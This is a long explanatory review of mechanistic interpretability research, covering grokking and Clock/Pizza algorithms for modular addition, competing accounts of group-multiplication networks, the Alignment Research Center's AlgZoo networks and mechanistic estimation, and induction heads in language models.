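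For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The circuit was therefore forming long before it noticeably improved accuracy. Over the next 4,600 passes, the network shed what it had memorised, and its accuracy jumped only then. The likely cause is weight decay, a part of the training procedure that continually shrinks the weights and so favours the general algorithm, which needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, these networks did not grok at all.

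Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the most complete demonstration of progress measures, but they note that researchers typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when the jump would come. In 2023, Varma and others started from the idea that a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one, and made two predictions that they then confirmed by experiment. A network that has grokked can lose the general solution if it is trained further on too few examples, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data may generalise only partly.

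### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues had checked networks with other depths, moduli and amounts of training data, and found broadly similar results. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the attention mechanism instead. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which just added the vectors of the two numbers. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but they computed the answer differently.

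The network with ordinary attention rotated points as described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The other used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum, so doubling the angle gives the answer. In the modulus-5 example, the midpoint of 3 and 4 is at 252°. Doubling this gives 504°, which is the same angle as 144°, the position of 2. ReLUs can double an angle without multiplying anything, because they can compute absolute values, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

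The weakness of this method is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their sums differ. The two algorithms therefore produce different logits:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor helps tell them apart because it makes the logit of the right answer in a Pizza network depend on the difference between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this logit varies among input pairs with the same difference, as a share of its overall variation. The share was 0.17 in the network with constant attention and 0.85 in the other.

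Another test uses gradients, which measure how a small nudge to an input vector changes a logit. The Pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so a nudge has the same effect whichever vector receives it. The Clock algorithm multiplies their coordinates, so the effects usually differ. The similarity of the two gradients averaged 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the other network. When the researchers kept a single circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75%. An analyst who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it and treated the remaining 25% as noise.

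Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. The learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became closer to ordinary, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Some networks may mix the two. Many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. The Clock account still held for the original network, but it applied much less widely than a reader of the first study would have guessed.

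### Two explanations of group multiplication

A group is a collection of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone by one in the collection. Rotations of a clock hand by whole hours form a group, and combining them is addition modulo 12. Another group, $S_5$, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. A network trained on $S_5$ receives two reorderings and must output the one that has the same effect as doing both.

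Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks with one algorithm, of which the rotation method is a special case. It relies on representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations, meaning that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On their account, the embedding stores the matrices, the neurons multiply them, and the last weights give each candidate $c$ the score

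$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the operation that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ equals $ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, exactly as in the transformer that added modulo 113.

Chughtai and colleagues' main network for $S_5$ used two representations. One records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices. Together, the scores from the two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and using these scores in place of the logits cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers ablated the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard $\rho(ab)$, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. But that part made up only 11% of the variance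 in the relevant neurons, and 77% reflected $a$ or $b$ alone. They did not explain in detail how ReLUs would multiply 4×4 matrices.

"A Toy Model of Universality" repeats the analysis on seven groups and two architectures, and presents the results as support for a weak form of universality. Every network seemed to use the same kind of algorithm, but which representations a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with its random starting weights.

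Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that many neurons took only a few distinct values before the ReLU. Each value corresponded to a coset, such as the set of all reorderings that put object 1 in place 5.

A network can use this to check whether the combined reordering puts object 1 in place 5. Suppose the first reordering moves object 1 to place $j$, and the second moves whatever is in place $j'$ to place 5. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if $j = j'$. A neuron can store the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five possible values of $j$, and the same numbers with opposite signs for $j'$. If the places match, the two values add to zero. If they don't, a positive sum activates the neuron, which lowers the logits of all answers that put object 1 in place 5. Other neurons with reversed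 signs handle the negative sums. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account on 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, the group of reorderings of six objects. Over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of these were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. The researchers also altered the networks in other ways, and the effects matched the account's predictions. For instance, it predicts that reversing the sign of one input's contribution will stop the values from cancelling, but that reversing both signs will do no harm.

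They could not find the stored matrices or the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described, except in the even-or-odd representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the network's logits match the representation account only because the network counts how many cosets $ab$ and $c$ share. The arithmetic supports this, because for the standard representation the trace equals the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. A network that compares positions object by object would therefore produce the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices, so a good fit to the logits could not show which one the network does.

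### How proofs compared the accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. In the standard representation of $S_5$, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space among themselves. Wu and colleagues call such a set $\mathcal{B}$ a $\rho$-set. The network has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ from the set, 25 pairs in all, and together these neurons give candidate $z$ for inputs $x$ and $y$ the score

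$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[a^\top (b-b')\right],$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector that all the neurons share. If $z$ is the right answer, then $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ changes nothing, and $b^\top\rho\, b'$ is largest where $b = b'$. Those are exactly the terms in which the ReLU is zero, so the largest products drop out of the sum. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some of the large products to pairs that do count, and the minus sign turns them into a penalty. This finally gave the ReLUs a definite job, and it involved no multiplication of matrices.

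It also explained why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had wondered about. The smallest $\rho$-set for the standard representation has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten and needs 100.

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks they trained on $S_5$. The representation account gave no useful guarantee either, because it leaves the ReLU step as a black box. The $\rho$-set account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input.

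The result of zero does not refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to decide for themselves how to turn that account into a proof. They say they may have made some assumptions harsher than necessary.

They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on networks that add modulo 53. The coset algorithm cannot work on this task because 53 is prime, so the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups that could supply useful cosets.

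| Change to the network | Accuracy on $S_5$ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse one input's sign | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.7% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83% |

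Every change had a similar effect, so these tests could not have shown that a network uses cosets. Stander and colleagues had given particular weight to the absolute-value test because it lowered the loss, which the representation account did not predict. That test also lowered the loss for arithmetic modulo 53.

The $\rho$-set account held for only 55 of the 100 networks, although all 100 met both earlier descriptions of individual neurons. In the other 45, the vector $a$ differed from neuron to neuron or some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues noticed this only because their proofs failed. The networks with varying $a$ also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.

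### One theory for all the solutions?

By 2024, researchers had described these networks' solutions in terms of clocks, pizzas, cosets and $\rho$-sets. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that the solutions for modular addition are versions of one strategy, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one solve a problem modulo 91 by solving it modulo 7 and modulo 13. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

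A prime modulus has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets. A neuron that follows a wave of some frequency is active for numbers that lie near one another once they are reordered according to that frequency. Each frequency then narrows the answer down to a different neighbourhood, and the right answer is the number that all the neighbourhoods share. They proved that $m$ random frequencies put the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$ (here an ordinary number), if

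$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough, which is close to the five in the original transformer. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$, and the counts in trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and multilayer perceptrons followed such a curve.

The distinction that Zhong and colleagues drew still holds, because Clock and Pizza networks produce different logits and make different errors. They count as one algorithm only in a description that leaves out how the neurons combine their inputs. The logarithmic curve makes the theory more than a relabelling, since the counts could have grown differently. However, the mathematics assumes that each neuron follows a single wave. If approximate cosets are real, they may also help explain why the interventions had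 similar results on $S_5$ and modulo 53.

Other researchers have asked why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a network with one hidden layer and no attention. After training, each neuron had input weights $\cos(w_k j + \phi)$ and output weights $\cos(w_k j + 2\phi)$, up to scale, so the shift of the output wave was always twice that of the input wave. Among neurons with the same frequency, the shifts $\phi$ were spread evenly around the circle.

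The reason this works is easiest to see if neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. A neuron then outputs $(\cos(w_k a+\phi)+\cos(w_k b+\phi))^2$. Multiplying by the output weight for candidate $c$ and averaging over all shifts leaves

$$\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w_k(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w_k(2b-c)).$$

Everything else cancels, and adding up the frequencies gives a peak at the right answer, with smaller false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. He and colleagues describe the cancelling as a majority vote among noisy neurons. ReLU neurons do something similar. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and others found in 2024 that a sum over such neurons approximates an integral whose value contains the same extra factor as the Pizza algorithm.

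He and colleagues also proved how a neuron settles on one frequency. Its random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts largest, with its input and output shifts closest to the two-to-one relation, grows exponentially faster than the rest. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that it might be possible to predict from a network's starting weights which features it would learn, and in this case it is. On this theory, grokking consists of memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay first removes noise and then refines the waves.

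An earlier analysis broke the weights into waves from the start, and so assumed that waves are the right description. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead derives the waves from statistics of the training data. It also extends the method to other tasks, with the aim of predicting a network's structure before training.

### What the repeated studies needed

Most of the measurements in these studies held up when other teams rechecked them. The numbers lie on circles, and the neurons match both representations and cosets. But the algorithms inferred from these observations needed correction, and each correction came from a different team than the one that had made the inference. Zhong and colleagues found the limits of the Clock account by varying a part of the design that had been held fixed. Wu and colleagues found what the coset account left out by studying how the neurons combine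 and by trying to turn the account into a proof. They also repeated the tests used to support the coset account on networks where it had to be false, and showed that those tests had been weak evidence for it.

The task made this work unusually easy. Researchers could run a network on every possible input, since there are only 14,400 pairs of reorderings in $S_5$. They could train a hundred copies with little compute, and mathematicians had long since worked out the relevant theory. Stander and colleagues list these advantages, but report that the project was still hard and the results surprised them. Language models offer almost none of these advantages. Nobody has a complete mathematical description of English to suggest which waves or cosets to look for, and the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues apply only to the task they came from. A large model also combines many circuits, while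 the network Nanda and colleagues studied needed only one.

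## Has any trained network been fully understood?

The best explanations of networks that do modular addition and group multiplication had gaps. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of even smaller networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The centre released them with a definition of full understanding. The largest network it believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers failed to fully understand one with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort.

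### Explanations as estimates

In the centre's view, explaining why a trained network performs well means working out from its weights how well it performs, which gives a "mechanistic estimate". If a network chooses between ten answers, 10% is a very crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. Running the network on a thousand inputs and counting the right answers would give a better figure, but wouldn't explain why the network is that accurate.

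The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with an extreme case. Suppose an explanation implies that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs checked, out of $2^n$ possible inputs. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator should give $100/2^n$, because the explanation gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those hundred. The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

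Compact proofs are also based on the weights, but the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) calls proof too strict for large networks because of its worst-case assumptions. A mechanistic estimate instead assumes that irregularities in the weights don't combine in any special way until someone points out that they do. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer. When the centre applied this approach to the transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees had. Unlike those guarantees, however, such an estimate can be wrong.

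The centre judges estimates in two ways. The first compares their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random samples will typically give its accuracy to within $\sqrt{0.953 \times 0.047/10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points. The centre conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

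More precisely, let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ sets the question we are asking about the network. The principle holds that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator $G$, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ of at most about the same length as $\theta$, such that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the estimator takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network and

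$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the error we would expect from $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. We include the variable $c$ because if there were only one question to answer, $\pi$ could simply state the answer.

Intuitively, any departure from what we would expect either has a cause or happens by chance. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50%. The cause might be that several gates share inputs, which the explanation can describe. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation can then list those bits, and the estimator can use its time to check the combinations.

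### Surprise accounting

The centre's other test, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a fact remains once we have an explanation for it. Something that had probability $p$ of happening by chance costs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The centre's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all come up heads, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, so about 106 bits of surprise remain. Two halves of the circuit feed this gate, and the gates in one half mirror those in the other so that the halves always give opposite answers.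 Checking this takes another 22 bits and leaves no surprise, since one of two opposites is always true. The total, counting both explanation and remaining surprise, falls to 23 bits.

By this measure, someone fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation used to select it. A training process that picks out one network in $2^k$ applies roughly $k$ bits of optimisation. Even a lookup table can count as full understanding of a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

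The number of bits depends on which alternatives were possible and how likely each was. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that an AND gate was the only alternative and was equally likely. The alternatives are much less obvious for a trained network.

### A network with 10 parameters

The centre has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update their hidden neurons with the same weights at each step. For numbers $x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}$ and $d$ neurons,

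$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_n.$$

The three matrices contain $d^2$, $d$ and $nd$ weights. The inputs are random draws from a standard normal distribution.

The simplest network in the centre's case study has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. An ideal version that the centre built by hand shows how this can work:

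$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the first number, the neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. After the second, they hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The logits are $x_1-x_0$ for the first position and $x_0-x_1$ for the second, so the higher logit always belongs to the smaller number. For 3 and 5, the logits are 2 and −2, so the network picks the 3.

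The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are less regular. Let $\Delta$ be the second logit minus the first. As long as the same neurons are active, $\Delta$ is a linear function, $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with both coefficients positive. The $(x_0, x_1)$ plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own coefficients. In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that every answer is right. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, and there the network can answer every input correctly only if its two coefficients are exactly equal, but they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$.

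This tilts the boundary where the network switches between answers by about $2^{-12}$ radians from the correct one on each side of the origin. Inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the predicted error rate is $2^{-11}/2\pi$, or about 1 in 13,000. That is very close to the rate the centre measured. Confirming it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

| What the explanation had to check | Surprise (bits) |
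|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each weight in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four of the wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the other two | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because the calculation is essentially exact. The centre considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation applied in training, which probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgement, as the centre gives no separate count of the optimisation.

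### From 32 parameters to 432

Going through every wedge works only for very small networks, because the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. The centre already considered a pure search inadequate for a network with four neurons and three numbers, which has 32 parameters. It used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of separate calculations. If two parts of the network behave almost alike, a researcher can analyse one and check that the other matches, which saves computation and bits. The centre produced two estimates that use different symmetries, and they roughly match the efficiency of sampling. The centre is less sure that this amounts to full understanding. The trained network is right 98.5% of the time, and a version the centre improved by hand is right 99.99% of the time.

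The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here the centre's researchers looked for features, as in an ordinary case study. They found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons and, after rescaling, follow a simple rule:

$$n_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4), \qquad n_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4).$$

The two neurons add up to the largest number so far (or zero, if all have been negative). At each step, neuron 2 stores the old maximum and neuron 4 stores how much the new number exceeds it by. If the network reads 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the pair goes from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.7) to (1.2, 0).

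Three other neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same difference, except that its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest. Neuron 1 combines those four neurons and leaves out the number two before the latest. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because omitting a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The centre built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

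The hand-built network doesn't show that the trained one is understood, although a hand-built copy was among the best pieces of evidence in the curve-detector study. The hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained one can't be a straightforward copy of it. The centre's account covers five neurons, and most of the other eleven have dense connections that nobody has matched to any part of the hand-built version. The account also treats weights close to 1 as exactly 1 and doesn't track the resulting errors, which grow as one neuron feeds into the next. It therefore can't predict that the accuracy will be 95.3% or explain why it isn't 99%.

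### Readers take up the challenge

The centre challenged others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the centre suggested adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's squared error over many altered copies.

At least two readers worked on the network in comments on the post. One of them modelled the signals entering neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 as a mixture of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The model fitted closely overall, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, but less well on some subsets of the data, where it was about 0.95. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern, had not studied most of the other neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

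The other reader, Martin Keane, found that ablating almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy. When Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. As the network processes more inputs, its hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle it has reached into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

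Keane's description relied on observed correlations, and a commenter replied that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those correlations from the weights. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that sequence is fixed, the computation is linear and can be studied with standard matrix methods. This comes much closer to deducing the network's behavior from its weights, but it describes only how the network responds to two numbers. The network makes no mistakes when the other eight are zero, so its errors must come from those eight, and an estimate of its accuracy would have to account for their effect.

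Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. Jacob Hilton, who wrote the AlgZoo post, was still presenting the networks as puzzles on 31 August 2026, in a talk titled *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

The centre has meanwhile concentrated on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, starting with averages and correlations and adding more complicated statistics for greater precision. For random networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

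The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes this as a bet that methods for random networks can later be adapted to follow each step of training. The AlgZoo network is hard because it is both trained and recurrent. The centre expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than the kind it has handled, because reusing the same weights at every step gives structure more chance to arise.

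### Is the standard too strict?

Beating sampling is probably too strict a test of whether an explanation is useful. The partial account of the 432-parameter network was good enough for the centre to build a more accurate one, and knowing that the smaller numbers cause the errors is useful information that a figure of 95.3% would not reveal. Sampling is also very hard to beat on networks this small, because each run takes very little compute. In the time that the $\rho$-set proofs took for networks trained on $S_5$, one could run about 4,800 random inputs. For a network that is right 99.99% of the time, this would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.01 percentage points, much closer than the proofs came. A sample can't provide a guarantee, but the comparison shows that an explanation can reveal a lot about a network and still give a less precise estimate of its accuracy than sampling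 does.

The standard is also lenient in that the centre accepts explanations as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use them. The method for random networks already predicts outputs without identifying any feature a person would recognise. The centre calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of monthly challenges that also uses tiny trained networks, people only have to reverse-engineer the algorithm. This is closer to what most case studies attempt, but the task doesn't specify how much of the network an answer may ignore.

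The case for a numerical standard is strongest where failures are rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a single case would take around $10^{18}$ samples, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each probability separately, using a few million samples in total, and multiply the three estimates. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested a simpler version of this on random networks. Their method estimated probabilities with a relative error below 30%, even for events 100 times rarer than a comparable number of samples could detect. An explanation that leaves out the messy part of a network would help little here, because the rare failure may be in that part.

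### Has the field neglected slightly complex models?

The centre argues that researchers who hope for complete explanations have "underinvested" in fully understanding slightly complex models and put too much effort into partly understanding enormous ones. Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so in its view fully understanding the AlgZoo networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. It suspects that confusion about what counts as an explanation has discouraged people from trying. The responses to the post give this some support, because two readers quickly found structure that the post had not described, without a new theory.

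But a language model might not solve the task the same way. The 432-parameter network uses only 16 neurons, compared with 22 in the centre's own design, and almost all of them matter. A larger network with spare capacity might keep its steps more separate and be easier to understand. If so, AlgZoo is difficult partly because its networks are so small, and solving them is less of a prerequisite than the centre believes.

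Neglect also can't be the whole explanation, because the centre has studied this family of networks for longer than any other in the collection. Its methods changed at each size, from checking every case to exploiting symmetries to looking for features, and it now regards all three analyses as a warm-up for an automated approach. More studies by hand would therefore be useful to it mainly as test cases, which it doesn't have many of yet. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the centre does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in finding structure in networks and using it in estimates, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

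## How did induction heads become a theory of in-context learning?

An explanation that covers only part of a network can still lead to a general theory. The best-known example in language models is the induction head, which completes patterns of the form A B … A with B, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Less than three months later, many of the same researchers proposed that these heads might account for most of what large language models learn from their prompts.

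### Two heads that complete a pattern

Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which a model could continue with "sat". If each word is one token, the circuit works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity across. The vector at "sat" now also records that the previous token was "cat".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query vector $q_i$ at the current position and a key vector $k_j$ at each earlier position, and attends most where $q_i \cdot k_j$ is largest. The query at the second "cat" encodes "cat". The keys come from what the first head copied, so the key at "sat" also encodes "cat", and the two match.
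3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "sat".

The circuit works because each key encodes the previous token rather than the token at its own position. A standard one-layer model can't build such keys, because no earlier layer has moved information between positions. Its heads can copy a word to places where that word is generally plausible, but they can't look up which word followed "cat" earlier in the text.

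Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. The researchers also checked the eigenvalues of the heads' weight matrices. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. The induction heads scored at the extreme for both matching and copying. The researchers had first noticed these heads by their strong connection to the previous-token head, but a strong connection alone would not have made the eigenvalues positive. They later corrected a diagram of these connections because of a software bug.

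### The claim about large models

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The term commonly refers either to few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt, or to a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) chose the second meaning because it was more general, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token.

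They hypothesised that induction heads, or heads with a similar mechanism, perform most in-context learning in large models. Such heads would also complete patterns approximately, by matching tokens similar to A and predicting something similar to B. The weights of large models were too hard to read, so the researchers defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

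They studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, and graded each line of evidence themselves. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
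| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| The heads also handle abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The mechanism is known from the weights | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the overall evidence for the weaker claim, that the heads contribute something to in-context learning, as strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones.

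The first evidence comes from training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Changes in individual predictions were also consistent with induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing the repeated name "Dursley", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

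This timing could have another cause. The models may have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow other mechanisms besides induction heads to form. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots from training for the large models, which makes a coincidence less surprising.

They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. Each head $h$ could mix a position's key with the previous one:

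$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + (1-\sigma(\alpha^h))\,k_{j-1}^h,$$

where training sets $\alpha^h$ and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. One-layer models, which otherwise learn little from context, now went through the same abrupt improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is good evidence that shifted keys are enough to produce the improvement, but a large model could also have other ways to achieve it.

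The strongest evidence came from ablations in small attention-only models, where almost all in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss gap, seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so the case for those relied partly on examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching word in a translation. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also met the random-token definition of an induction head. These few chosen examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning the heads account for.

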